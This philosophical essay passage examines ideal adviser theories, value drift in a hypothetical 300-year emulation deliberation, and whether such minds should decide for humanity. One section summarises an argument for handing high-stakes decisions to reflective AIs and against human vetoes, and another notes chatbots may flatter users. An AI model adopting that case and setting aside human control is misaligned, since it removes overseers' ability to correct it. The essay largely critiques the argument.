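The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to everyone at once in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). His proposed goal for a very powerful AI was "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had "grown up farther together" (quoted in full in *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*). The AI would act on these wishes where they agree.

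Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes an AI that would do what existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. It would act only as far as most people, extrapolated in this way, would predictably want the same things. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, but they might never agree on pizza toppings.

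The 300-year project would partly test this proposal. The successors think fast and have grown up together, but they don't know everything and there are only 500 of them. It is unclear whether a vote of 350 to 150 would show enough agreement for an AI to act on.

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, could end up empty. If knowing more would replace the hunter's wishes with the scientist's, we might ask why the hunter should care about the scientist's wishes. A defender can answer that the hunter also wants healthy children, and that the scientist knows far better how to keep them alive. So the hunter has good reason to take the scientist's advice about disease, but little reason to care about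 the board.

### Comparing every possible life

The philosopher Connie Rosati published two objections to ideal advisers in 1995, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. The first is that my adviser may not care about what I care about. For example, a woman might freely tell her friends their faults. Her adviser has to empathize with her friends to understand how much this hurts them. But the woman may have no empathy herself, so she may not care what her adviser wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them is obsessed with it.

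Rosati also argued that these theories identify a person with their current motives, and so can't properly address what kind of person to become. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among their motives. If the blunt woman would like to be kinder, her adviser's concern for her friends already connects with something she wants. This seems right, but the reply works only for people who have such an ideal. If Ruth has no wish to become the kind of person her successor is, Rosati's objection still applies.

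Her second objection is that no adviser could compare all the lives open to someone. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is easy, because eating one doesn't alter your tastes. But it takes one sort of person to appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others and a different sort to appreciate a life of determined obtuseness. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it would have no character of its own on which to base a preference.

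Sobel had made a related argument in 1994, which *Against utilitarianism*, a post on LessWrong, reconstructs step by step. Suppose the adviser learns about the possible lives by living them. If it lives them one after another and remembers them all, it can't find out what it is like to spend a whole life in one village without ever having seen anywhere else. If it forgets each life before starting the next, it will collect separate verdicts that may conflict. Sobel also suggested that the adviser might go mad, or think our lives so pathetic that it wished us dead.

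Several replies lower the requirements on the adviser. Anton Tupa, whose thesis the LessWrong post discusses, argues that one can judge a life from facts about it without taking up the point of view of the person living it. Stephen Campbell, in another thesis, accepts a rough ranking, since nobody can rank ice creams perfectly either. The post rejects the premise that the adviser must never err, because any moral system can go wrong in some situation. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments affect only theories that require complete information. A theory based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing might survive them.

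These replies work, but they mean that the adviser's verdict no longer settles what is good for anyone. An adviser with incomplete knowledge and a rough ranking may still be worth consulting, as a doctor is. John Stuart Mill's version of the test, which Sobel credits with inspiring the approach, relies on the judgment of people who are fully acquainted with both options. The successors have lived both as human beings and as emulations, so they have some claim to judge between those, but they last had human bodies 300 years ago. Ruth probably knows more than her successor about what it is like to drive a bus, and neither of them has lived in a colony.

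### Many ways to be fully informed

Even with a perfect memory and a steady character, a person could become different advisers depending on how the facts were presented. The philosopher David Velleman raised this objection to Brandt's theory in 1988, arguing that the same facts can be presented in many ways and that people respond differently to different presentations. Ruth could learn the death rate of a colony from a table or from films of every funeral. Both could be complete and accurate, but the films might put her off settlement for good, and Brandt's requirement that the facts be vivid doesn't determine which presentation is correct.

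Don Loeb (1995) added practical problems, which *Against utilitarianism* summarises. It might take lifetimes to learn enough, and a person's judgements could keep changing as they learned more. We could limit the information to the science of the person's own day, but then what is good for them would depend implausibly on when they lived. The successors' several lifetimes help with the first problem, but their judgements could still keep changing, because there is no reason to expect their learning to be complete after 300 years.

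The best reply is to accept some vagueness. As one reader of the LessWrong post argued, a definition of baldness shouldn't classify one head as bald and another as not bald when they differ by a few hairs. Similarly, if some well-informed versions of you recommend one life and some recommend another, perhaps neither life is better for you. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith concedes in *On the limits of idealized values* that his possible idealized selves might disagree about a great deal. But hardly any of them would devote themselves to eating bricks, so he can still call that a mistake.

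How much this reply helps depends on the question. If every version of Ruth opposed a colony that practised slavery, it wouldn't matter that they disagreed about music. But if those who saw the films opposed all settlement and those who saw the tables favoured it, there would be no fact about whether the ideally informed Ruth wants settlement, which is the question the organisers need to answer.

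### Why idealize at all

Ideal adviser theories usually say that things are good for us because we would want them under ideal conditions, rather than the reverse. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked the more basic question of why, if our wants make things good, we shouldn't go by the wants we actually have.

Enoch compares idealizing to replacing a watch's battery. We replace the battery because the time is independent of the watch, and a fresh battery makes the reading more likely to be right. If the reading determined the time, the watch would always be right and the battery would not matter. Similarly, he argues, the natural reason to improve Ruth's information before asking what she wants is to make her answer more likely to match some independent truth, but the theories he is criticizing deny that there is such a truth.

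Sobel replies that we have a simpler reason to idealize, because people should know what they are choosing. Someone who wants to find out which ice cream you like best might cleanse your palate between flavours, make sure you are equally hungry each time and change the order. These steps ensure that you respond to the ice cream itself, without assuming that there is a correct favourite independent of your tastes. Enoch answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. In 2005, he had already allowed one exception, for philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary understanding of value instead of describing it.

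Sobel's reply seems good for the kind of case he has in mind, but it justifies less than the organisers need. It gives Ruth a reason to trust a version of herself who has found out what life in a colony would be like. But a taster who came to prefer liquorice after 300 years of eating almost nothing else would not have discovered which flavour they liked at the start. Much of the change in the successors' concerns could be like this. Their new concerns may be entirely reasonable, but Ruth would need a reason to adopt them beyond the fact that the successors know what the options are like.

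### Galaxy Joe

Carlsmith had long treated a theory of this kind as his best guess about ethics. *On the limits of idealized values* explains why he came to doubt that it could supply an authoritative standard. Full information is far more than a human brain can hold, so he imagines his idealized self as "galaxy Joe", a being with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world made of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. He can explain the appeal only by saying that it is a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz. When asked whether the pattern is conscious, he says that the closest short answer is no. He gravely tells Carlsmith that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake.

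We can't use Carlsmith's values to judge whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone badly wrong, because on this theory the output of the idealization defines those values. We first need to know which process of idealization is the right one.

Carlsmith considers three things that might settle how a person should reflect. The facts alone don't, because they don't determine how to weigh simple principles against strong intuitions, or explain why a calm mood is better than an angry one. Your present attitudes might, but you may be torn about how to reflect, and you could also be wrong about it. Appealing to your idealized attitudes is circular, like a group trying to choose its voting system by using the best voting system.

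Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the standard is what ten copies of you would want after reflecting for a thousand years, provided that ten other copies would approve each step after a thousand years of their own. Carlsmith asks why it should not be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of checkers. The same question applies to the organisers' choice of 500 people and 300 years. Those numbers may be sensible given the budget, but they don't make the result the truth about what anyone should value.

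Carlsmith concludes that people partly have to create their values by choosing. Idealized selves are "candidate advisors", and each person decides how far to listen to them. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend can simply reject that self. Ruth can do the same, even if all her possible successors agree.

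This largely frees Ruth, but she can still be wrong. If she favours settlement because she thinks colonists could phone home, she is wrong about a fact, and her successor can correct her. Carlsmith also says he would be strongly inclined to trust a version of himself that could see far more of the world but was not much cleverer than he is. He becomes less confident as that version becomes harder to understand.

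### Deciding how to reflect

The researcher Lukas Gloor reaches a similar view by looking at what a person would have to decide during reflection. He distinguishes the reflection environment (the options available) from the reflection strategy (how the person uses them). His favourite environment is something like a mansion by a lake, with a very capable AI adviser and the means to run experiments in virtual reality. For example, a person could create a copy of their younger self and see what it came to value if it read the same books in a different order.

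Strategies for reflection range from conservative, where a person protects certain convictions throughout, to open-minded, where a person tries to learn as much as possible before settling on anything. Two people in identical mansions could therefore reach different conclusions because one had decided in advance that slavery was wrong and the other had agreed to consider every argument for it. Gloor thinks neither end of the range is superior. An open-minded person can stay undecided forever, reach an answer that depends on small details of the procedure, or may meet arguments that work by exploiting weaknesses in the human mind. He imagines a sweet so delicious that people who taste it will give up all their other values for more, and feel that they have learned something about morality.

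Comfort could distort reflection too. Inside the mansion nobody is poor or ill, and no one outside needs urgent help. Some people devote their lives to a cause because they are desperate to stop something terrible, and they might never have done so in a place where nothing terrible happened. The emulations' pleasant virtual world could distort their reflection in the same way.

Gloor's distinction also implies that the organisers can't stay neutral, because they supply the environment in which the 500 reflect. The 500 bring their own strategies and change them as they go. Calling the outcome Ruth's considered view assumes that she would have endorsed both the environment and the strategies, and nobody has asked her how many of her views she wants to protect from argument.

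### Set problems and open questions

Plans of this sort often let copies of someone think for a very long time. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong objects that "more thinking" can mean solving specific problems or changing one's own values, and that changing values is much riskier. He writes that doing whatever a copy of him would recommend after ten thousand years of thought about morality "seems to positively beg for value drift". He would be much happier to have ten copies spend a subjective week on each of ten theorems and return a proof or a counterexample.

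The theorem project involves about two years of thought in total, compared with 150,000 years for the 500 successors. No copy is away long enough to change much, and other people can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. For cases in between, Armstrong suggests looking at how long the copies think, what kind of problem they work on and how much information they send back. A deliberation about what humanity should value does badly on the first two. It could do better on the third if the successors returned only a yes or no, but then nobody could follow their reasons.

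One reader asked why the copies couldn't spend their first few years working out how to prevent drift. Armstrong answered that he had often raised the danger with people planning such simulations and found they had not considered it. He compared the plan to locking AI safety researchers in a house for ten years with no internet. He said everyone would see the flaws in that, but people become less critical when the house is a simulation. Another reader preferred a few years in a virtual copy of a pleasant town, with at least 30 people in all, including plenty of the researchers' friends and family.

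The first reader also pointed out that values may soon drift quickly in the real world, so a well-designed virtual one could be safer. That is fair, and it means Ruth's values are not a fixed standard either. But she is only a few months older when the successors report, so most of the gap between her values and theirs must come from changes in theirs.

### Telling reflection from drift

Value drift is change that good reasons do not explain, so to identify it we need a way to tell whether a change has good reasons behind it. We could ask whether the earlier self would approve of the result, whether the later self approves of it, or whether each step in the change was sound.

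Requiring the earlier self's approval protects people from being turned into something they would hate, but it would also have prevented much moral progress. A slave trader in 1780 might have been horrified to learn that he would become an abolitionist. People also sometimes approve of changes that make them worse, as when a member of a sect hopes to stop asking questions.

The later self's approval is too easy to get. The friends who became vampires, for example, recommend becoming one. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who became an egoist this way would be glad to have read it.

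Judging each step looks more promising. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay proposes small steps in which each version of a person approves the next, and Carlsmith thinks it would be reasonable to defer to this process. He credits the researcher Carl Shulman with a useful test for bad steps, which is whether the same method could have persuaded the person of anything. This test rules out hypnosis and perhaps a gifted orator. However, it would also rule out some ordinary attachments, since people come to love whichever town they grew up in, and it wouldn't rule out the novel, whose effect depends on its content.

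A series of sound steps can also lead to a terrible conclusion. In an earlier post, *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong imagined becoming steadily more altruistic. The first version of him wants to care more about other people. Later versions extend their concern to animals, then to all living things because the boundary of sentience is unclear, and then to everything because the boundary of life is also unclear. The last version notices that animals eat one another and damage valuable rocks, so it decides to destroy all life.

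| Change | Would the earlier self approve of the result? | Does the later self approve? | Does each step look sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sect member loses the habit of asking questions through years of chanting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Altruist becomes an egoist after reading the novel | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Slave trader becomes an abolitionist after reading former slaves' memoirs | No | Yes | Yes |
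| Armstrong comes to favour the end of all life | No | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows have the same answers, so no combination of these tests can separate them. Someone might object that one of Armstrong's steps is mistaken, because a blurred boundary between living and non-living things doesn't show that they are the same. But the slave trader may also have changed his mind by noticing that a boundary he relied on was arbitrary. We call one change progress and the other a catastrophe largely because of what we already value.

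The tests can still expose some failures. If the successors' logs showed that support for settlement collapsed after a hypnotist visited, nobody would need a theory of ideal reflection to discount the result. But finding no failures would not prove that the successors had reflected well. Even if they reasoned perfectly, they would be misled by a library that held 300 accurate reports of failed colonies and none of successful ones.

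### Deliberative polls as a yardstick for chatbots

Some researchers already use considered opinion as a standard for judging other kinds of persuasion. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) examines whether AI chatbots influence people's political views in a good way. Because people disagree about which views are good, the researchers looked for a process that most could accept as fair, and chose deliberative polling. If talking to a chatbot moves people in the same direction as a deliberative poll did, the researchers count this as some evidence that the influence is benign.

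They recruited 4,088 Americans and used 65 proposals from four earlier polls, including America in One Room. Each participant rated proposals on one topic, talked to one of six chatbots, and then rated the proposals again. Three-quarters were asked to discuss the proposals, while the rest, a control group, chatted about travel. The discussions of the proposals lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44 percent of the participants who had one said it had changed their views.

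Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the polls, both on American politics and on rules for chatbots. Chance would produce links this strong only about 1 or 2 percent of the time. The control group showed no such link, and the six chatbots had very similar effects. On these questions, deliberation in the polls had brought the average Democrat and the average Republican 0.31 points closer on a scale from 0 to 10, but the chatbots did not bring them closer at all. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, but did not test this.

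The government bond for newborns, one of the 65 proposals, lost most of its Democratic support in Dallas. If chatbots are judged by how well they match the poll, one that talks people out of the bond looks better than one that talks them into it. That would be reasonable if the Dallas participants had learned something important about the bond, but a chatbot that turned people against it with a clever slogan would match the poll just as well. The researchers accept that a chatbot may change minds by quite different means. They advise against training models to match the polls, and note that a chatbot might sometimes give people better information than a poll did.

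*DeliberationBench* also leaves out subjects such as immigration because the relevant facts had changed within a few years. A standard based on considered opinion therefore needs regular updating, and one based on a single 300-year deliberation might be hard to update at all. The paper gives considered opinion a much smaller role than the organisers would. It uses the polls to judge the influence of chatbots, and nobody who talks to a chatbot has to accept what the participants in Dallas concluded.

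### What Ruth would have agreed to

Finally, the organisers might argue that Ruth would have agreed to give up settling the stars if she had reflected for 300 years, and that acting on the successors' verdict therefore respects her will.

Ronald Dworkin, who also wrote about Margo's directive, attacked arguments of this form in the 1970s. His target was John Rawls's theory of justice, which asks what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose that on Monday you would have sold a painting for $100 because you didn't know it was valuable. If you find out on Tuesday, a court can't make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because you would have agreed on Monday.

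In that example the hypothetical seller knows less than the real one, while Ruth's successor knows more than Ruth. But more knowledge doesn't turn hypothetical consent into actual consent. Suppose Ruth owns a painting and would sell it today for $10,000 if she understood the art market perfectly. A dealer who knows this still isn't entitled to take the painting from her wall and leave the money on the table. Dworkin allowed that a hypothetical agreement can draw attention to some other reason for a rule, such as that it is fair or in a person's interest. That reason then has to justify the rule, and the organisers should give it to Ruth directly.

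Enoch, who had questioned idealization in 2005, defended a limited role for hypothetical consent in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017). He argued that autonomy includes both sovereignty, which is having the final say over your own affairs, and non-alienation, which is having a life that fits your own deep commitments. On his view, only actual consent can respect sovereignty, but what you would have agreed to can matter for non-alienation, even if nobody asked you.

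Doctors have a good reason to give blood to an unconscious patient who needs it, because most people would consent. But a committed Jehovah's Witness would refuse, and her hypothetical refusal counts because it comes from a faith she actually holds. Suppose a doctor is sure that she would lose her faith after 300 years of study and then accept the blood. Treating her on that basis would not protect her from alienation, because it would go against the commitments she has now.

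The same distinction applies to Ruth. If her successor opposes settlement because distant colonies could keep slaves, and she already hates slavery, she can learn something from its verdict about what her own commitments require. If it opposes settlement because of a concern it developed in its second century, its agreement is no substitute for hers. The organisers can ask her in either case, since she is awake and able to answer.

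## When the loss of representativeness matters, and what could limit it

How much it matters that the 500 successors have changed depends on how people use their verdict, because each use requires something different of them. Suppose the organisers announce that 30 percent of the successors favour settling other star systems. An editor might print this as public opinion, a political scientist might treat it as an experimental result, a philosopher might take it as evidence about what is right, and a government might simply obey it.

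| Use of the verdict | What it requires of the 500 | Effect of 300 years of change |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting what the public thinks now | Members who hold the public's present views | Makes the figure useless |
| Learning what people would think under stated conditions | A fair draw, and conditions that someone has written down | None, because the organisers wanted to measure the change |
| Finding out what is morally true | Good judgement | Harmful only if it damages their judgement |
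| Deciding on humanity's behalf | Permission from the people who will live with the decision | May take the successors beyond what those people agreed to |

The editor's mistake is easy to avoid, since an ordinary poll would give the right figure within days. The political scientist doesn't need the successors to still resemble the people who were copied, just as a doctor who tests a drug on a random sample of patients doesn't need them to still resemble untreated patients afterwards. Dropouts, vague conditions or a single run whose result depended on luck could all spoil the experiment, but these problems are separate from the loss of representativeness.

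The philosopher doesn't need the successors to resemble the original people either. If there are moral truths, we should ask whether the successors are good at finding them. Choosing people by lot would still help a little, because if people who started with every outlook in the country ended up agreeing, nobody could say that the organisers had picked a group whose politics favoured that conclusion.

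Even on the first day, resembling the public would not be enough to give the government the authority to pass laws. Respondents in a good opinion poll also resemble the public, but they are not given that power. The organisers also drew their sample from one country. A country with forty million adults would get about three places in a sample of 500 drawn from all the world's adults. If the aim was to decide for humanity, the sample was wrong from the start.

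### Why the loss might matter little

Some people think that good decisions matter more than who makes them, even when the decision is about humanity's whole future. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, provided the AIs think carefully about ethics and revise their values as they learn. People would hand over power only after the AIs had proved trustworthy and made good decisions in smaller matters, such as running a company. Much of this argument would also apply to the successors, although the essay isn't about emulations.

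Part of the argument is that, over very long periods, values must either stay roughly the same or change. They would stay the same only if someone locked them in, as if the ancient Egyptians had forced every later society to share their values. If values change, the distant future will seem alien to us whoever is in charge, so strange values aren't an objection to reflective AIs in particular. Bentham's Bulldog adds that, without lock-in, values will probably drift towards whichever ones spread most efficiently, and there is no reason to expect those to be ours or right.

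The other part concerns what democracy is for. Bentham's Bulldog writes that, on several plausible views, a way of making decisions should be judged by how good the decisions are. Few people think it unjust that children can't vote, and we wouldn't ask people who know nothing about cancer to choose which treatments scientists develop. The essay also cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could one day be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans. If AIs were more likely than people to take those minds' interests seriously, billions of beings might benefit for every human who lost a say.

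A supporter of the successors could add that the present public is a poor sample of the people whom settlement would affect, since nearly all of them would be born later. This is a good point, but the successors started as members of the same public, so they aren't a good sample of future people either. Both groups would act as trustees for future people, and we would have to ask which would do it better.

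The larger the future, the more beings gain from following the successors if they judge better than the public, and the more beings lose if 300 years in a virtual world have made the successors slightly indifferent to suffering. Large stakes therefore don't settle whether to follow them, and are mainly a reason to check their conclusions. If civilization lasts another million years, a year of checking would take about a millionth of that time.

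The dilemma about changing values also leaves out the option of waiting. A public that rejects the successors' verdict this year hasn't locked anything in, because it can accept the same verdict in 20 years. Bentham's Bulldog says the essay is mainly about whether to hand over decisions, not when, but the timing matters a great deal to people alive now. Nearly everyone in a town will be dead within a century, and the people who replace them will have other views, but that doesn't entitle anyone to cast those future residents' votes today.

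### Laws that people can call their own

Lafont's complaint that a changed sample can't speak for the public rests on the view that self-governing citizens must be able to see themselves as joint authors of the laws that others force them to obey. They can do so only if their fellow citizens offer them reasons they can accept. Otherwise they are just complying, even if the laws are excellent. On this view, even a wise decision denies people this joint authorship if it bypasses the public, and that loss matters apart from the decision's results.

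Lafont also makes a practical argument, using an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. In the example, a country's mild criminal sentences work well until someone on community service commits a horrific crime and politicians start to demand harsher punishments. Pettit would put sentencing under a commission that represents experts and the people as a whole, partly to protect it from such moments. Lafont replies that this would only delay the argument. When the public has argued its way to a decision, there are people ready to defend it against attack. In most of Europe, she says, it would be hard to whip up support for the death penalty because the public has settled the question, while in the United States it remains open.

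Politicians can sometimes act first and persuade the public afterwards. France abolished the death penalty in 1981, when polls showed that most people wanted to keep it, and the public came to accept abolition later. But French voters could have voted those politicians out at the next election, and a later parliament could have tried to reverse the decision. If the successors banned settlement, the ban would have to last for centuries, and each generation would need its own reason to keep it.

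### Three centuries between March and July

Suppose that a country's support for settlement fell in the ordinary way, from 60 to 30 percent over 300 years. Nobody would say that its citizens had stopped representing the public, because they would be the public. Why should we object when the successors make the same change?

When a country's views change over 300 years in the ordinary way, the people with the new views are the ones who live with the results. With an election every four years, the country also gets 75 chances to vote, and each generation can resist the next. But the emulations go through their 300 years between March and July. The originals are only 110 days older, and they and nearly everyone else in the country still hold their old opinions, which the emulations no longer share.

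When a society abandons the customs of people who died long ago, those people can't object and don't have to live with the result. Ruth is still alive, so she can object, and she may have to live with the result for decades. But she can also ask her successor why they gave up a belief that seems obvious to her, and argue with the answer, which nobody in 1726 could do with a person from 2026.

Ordinary change in values is often undemocratic. For most of the last 300 years, women and enslaved people had no vote. Wars and new machines changed what people valued without their consent, and children don't choose who brings them up. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people already hand the future to later generations whose values they don't fully share, and few would want to prevent it. That is true, but people hand it over gradually, and they have no alternative because they die. The organisers,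 by contrast, can wait while the public considers the successors' reasons.

Elections would also give the public very little control over minds that run this fast. If voters could dismiss the successors every four years, the successors would live through 4,000 subjective years between votes. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of whether institutions could keep the same values for millions of years, raises a similar concern. If machines sped up the processes behind wars and shifts of power as much as they sped up thinking, biological humans could see a great deal of turmoil in a single year. Any check on the successors would therefore have to work on their timescale, or the organisers would have to pause them.

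### A vote by the originals

The simplest check is to have each original listen to their own successor and say whether they accept the conclusion. But the 500 can consent only for themselves. If the verdict is to bind Clara, who wasn't in the sample, she and the rest of the public need a vote too.

A referendum would preserve self-government, but Lafont points out that if voters don't know a mini-public's reasons, they will decide on their uninformed opinions and the benefits of deliberation will be lost. In our example, 60 percent would vote to settle the stars, as they would have done in March, and the 150,000 years of thought would not have affected the result.

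The originals could help the organisers find out whether this is likely. Suppose the originals spend a weekend together, with their successors as the visiting experts. If support among the originals falls from 60 to 35 percent, the successors' reasons can evidently persuade ordinary people, and a long public campaign might work. If it falls only to 58 percent, the successors will probably lose a referendum. The test might overstate how persuasive the successors are, because people may be too quick to trust someone who shares their childhood memories.

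Bentham's Bulldog objects to giving people any veto, arguing that Magnus Carlsen, one of the strongest chess players in history, would not play better if an amateur could veto his moves. But Carlsen and the amateur both want checkmate, and Carlsen's results prove that he is better at achieving it, whereas Ruth and her successor may disagree about the goal itself.

The essay's other objection to human control is harder to answer. People tend to accept the moral corrections they mind least, so the errors that remain will be the ones they are most reluctant to give up. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to mostly ignore an AI that told them to take wild animal suffering seriously. So a referendum is likely to block the successors' most important advice if they are right, but also their most dangerous advice if they are wrong.

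In our example, though, a public veto guards against the wrong risk. The public wants to launch the ships and the successors don't, so if the public has the last word, the ships leave and nobody can call them back. For a step like this, the organisers could require both groups to agree. Suppose settlement would be a disaster, and the public has a 30 percent chance of wrongly approving it and the successors a 20 percent chance. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve only 6 percent of the time. But the rule would also stop good projects. If settlement would succeed, and the public had a 30 percent chance of wrongly refusing it and the successors a 20 percent chance, again independently, at least one group would refuse 44 percent of the time.

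That drawback may be acceptable when people can reconsider a refusal but can't undo a launch. But the two groups' mistakes wouldn't really be independent, since the successors began as copies of members of the public. The rule would also give 500 people a veto over everyone else, so the public would have to agree to it first and probably put a time limit on it.

### Reflection in stages

The organisers could also seek the originals' approval along the way. Twenty stages of 15 subjective years would fit into 20 weeks. The emulations would run from Monday until midday on Saturday, and the originals would review their progress over the rest of the weekend. The technicians would have to pause the emulations during each review, because otherwise the emulations would live through another four years before the originals reached a decision.

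At each stage, the originals would judge a fairly small change, and a large majority might approve it. But most of the originals could still object to at least one stage. Suppose that 95 percent approve each stage, and that objecting to one stage makes a person neither more nor less likely to object to another. Then only about 36 percent (0.95²⁰) would approve all 20 stages, and roughly 320 of the 500 originals would have objected to at least one.

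| Originals who approve each stage | Approve all of 5 stages | Approve all of 20 stages |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 55% | 5% | 0.0006% |

The share of originals who approve every stage depends heavily on whether the same people keep objecting. If the same 25 vote no each time, 95 percent will have approved everything. If a different 25 object each time, all 500 will have objected once by the last stage. The vote totals would be identical in both cases, so the organisers would have to keep each person's answers to know which had happened.

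Using fewer stages might not help. If 95 percent accept 15 years of change and objections build up at the same rate, about 81 percent will accept 60 years of it, and five stages of 60 years will again give 36 percent. Smaller stages make each vote easier to win without making the whole change more acceptable.

Small steps may even hide how far things have gone. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh explains in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* how one decision can help bring about another that it doesn't logically require. On his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, he describes a version in which people don't bother to resist small changes, so a series of them can get through. He considers this plausible but far from certain. He also warns against making too much of such arguments. People sensibly create police forces, even though doing so is a step towards a possible police state. By the same reasoning,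 the chance of a bad ending is not enough to rule out the first 15 years of reflection.

The problem is worse if the emulations approve their own stages. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) imagines offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 percent less reluctant to murder. He could give the money to charity and would still be a pacifist, so he accepts. Suppose every version of Gandhi is willing to lose five percentage points of the original reluctance, but no more. The original Gandhi plans to stop at 95 percent, but the Gandhi at 95 percent is happy to go down to 90, and so on. After 20 such steps he has no reluctance left, even though every version of him approved the next one.

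Alexander suggests that Gandhi choose a limit at the start and set a penalty for crossing it, for example by giving his most valued possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. The organisers could similarly compare each stage with the first day instead of with the stage before. The public might list a few commitments in advance, such as a ban on slavery, and have the technicians pause the project if more than a tenth of the emulations abandoned one. At the end, the originals could vote on the entire change as well as on its parts.

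A limit like this also blocks improvement. *Mahatma Armstrong* is a story about a man whose growing altruism leads him to destroy all life. In the comments, one reader suggested letting people's values move only two or three steps from where they started, but also recognized that too strict a check would leave no room for growth, because a deeply racist person would never approve a version of themselves who wasn't racist. So it matters which commitments are made permanent. Few people would regret a permanent rule against slavery, but fixing the public's present opinion of settlement would defeat the purpose of asking anyone to reflect on it.

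The originals would change too. After 20 weekends of hearing the successors' reasons, they would know far more about the subject than their neighbours, much as members of a survey panel change after answering many questionnaires. The organisers could recruit a new random sample for each review, but its members would have to learn about all the earlier stages in a single weekend.

### Waking the saved copies

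Technicians could also keep an untouched copy of each person from the day of the scan and wake it later to judge what the successors had concluded. *AGI and Lock-in* discusses this method at length. Writing preserves only a little of what someone thought, so we can't find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have said about new technologies. A stored mind could answer such questions in detail. With digital error correction and backups in different places, it could stay unchanged for as long as anyone maintained the computers.

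A newly woken copy of Ruth would have her values as they were in March. Unlike the living Ruth, it could study at the successors' speed, so if it spent a subjective month on their arguments, only 43 minutes would pass outside. The organisers could also wake several copies and show each one the arguments in a different order, which they could not do with one living person.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests looking for several signs that a later mind has drifted. One is that its wishes plainly contradict something the earlier mind clearly said. Another is that a less informed copy, after reading an accurate summary of the later mind's reasoning, concludes that the later mind has broken a rule the copy never wanted broken. A third is that the later mind's verdict depends on something that shouldn't matter by its own standards, such as which argument it heard first. If five copies of Ruth reject settlement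 after hearing the case against it first, and five others accept it after hearing the case for it first, neither answer deserves much weight.

Several copies can also correct one another's random mistakes. If each had a 10 percent chance of reaching the wrong conclusion and their errors were independent, the majority of nine copies would be wrong only about once in 1,100 attempts. But nine copies of Ruth would share her blind spots, and all nine might believe the same misleading briefing.

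It is also hard to decide how much to tell them. A copy that gets an hour's explanation may reject a sound conclusion because it seems strange. A copy that gets 50 years to study will understand much more but will be well on the way to becoming another successor. The same difficulty arises in *AGI and Lock-in*, which acknowledges that its methods could prevent change that comes from learning as well as unwanted drift. An institution that feared drift enough could keep its values stable by refusing to investigate philosophical ideas at all, even if reflection would show those values to be incoherent.

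The most serious drawback could be moral. Suppose the organisers wake ten copies of each of the 500 after every century. Over three centuries, that makes 15,000 people, each of whom remembers going to be scanned and then finds that they exist to sit on a review panel. Somebody would have to give them a life afterwards or switch them off. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that some of its techniques, including repeatedly resetting a mind to an earlier state, would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds. The originals already have lives of their own and can do some of the same work.

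### New members

The organisers could bring people in from outside instead of consulting them. Every ten subjective years, or about every three and a half days outside, the 50 longest-serving emulations could retire and 50 newly copied members of the public could replace them. The group would then always include people with recent memories of ordinary life. After the first century, nobody would have been there for more than 100 years, and the average would be about 50.

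This would need 1,450 extra people by the end of the 300 years, and the retired members would still need somewhere to live. It would also give up some expertise, since nobody could spend two centuries on a single problem. More importantly, the group's culture could still drift a long way from the public's, even though none of its members had been there very long. Fifty newcomers would join 450 people who already had their own customs, heroes and standards of a good argument, and many would probably adapt, as the Bennington students did.

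The organisers could also no longer claim to show what people would think after 300 years of reflection, because nobody would have reflected for that long. They would instead learn what a community concludes over 300 years as its members are replaced, which may be closer to how a real society thinks.

### Narrower questions and less power

Stuart Armstrong prefers set problems to open-ended moral thought, which suggests giving the emulations a narrower task. They could work out whether Earth could enforce a ban on slavery in a colony 50 light years away, rather than decide what humanity should value. Because the emulations would supply only facts and leave the choice of values to the public, it would matter less if their own values had changed.

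Even when the questions are narrow, somebody still has to decide how much the risk of slavery counts against the possible benefits of settlement. Values can also affect the answers without anyone noticing. A successor who has come to hate the idea of colonies may choose gloomier assumptions about how colonists would behave and sincerely regard them as realistic. Other people would therefore have to be able to check the calculations.

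The organisers could instead keep the open-ended question and take away the successors' power. Of the advisory roles that Lafont suggests for mini-publics, drawing attention to neglected issues might suit the successors best. She thinks a mini-public in this role should mainly identify decisions that affect people's rights and welfare so much that the public has to know about them, rather than recommend a policy. For example, the successors might warn that an apparently minor choice about engine design would determine whether anyone could ever recall the ships, and leave the public to debate what to do.

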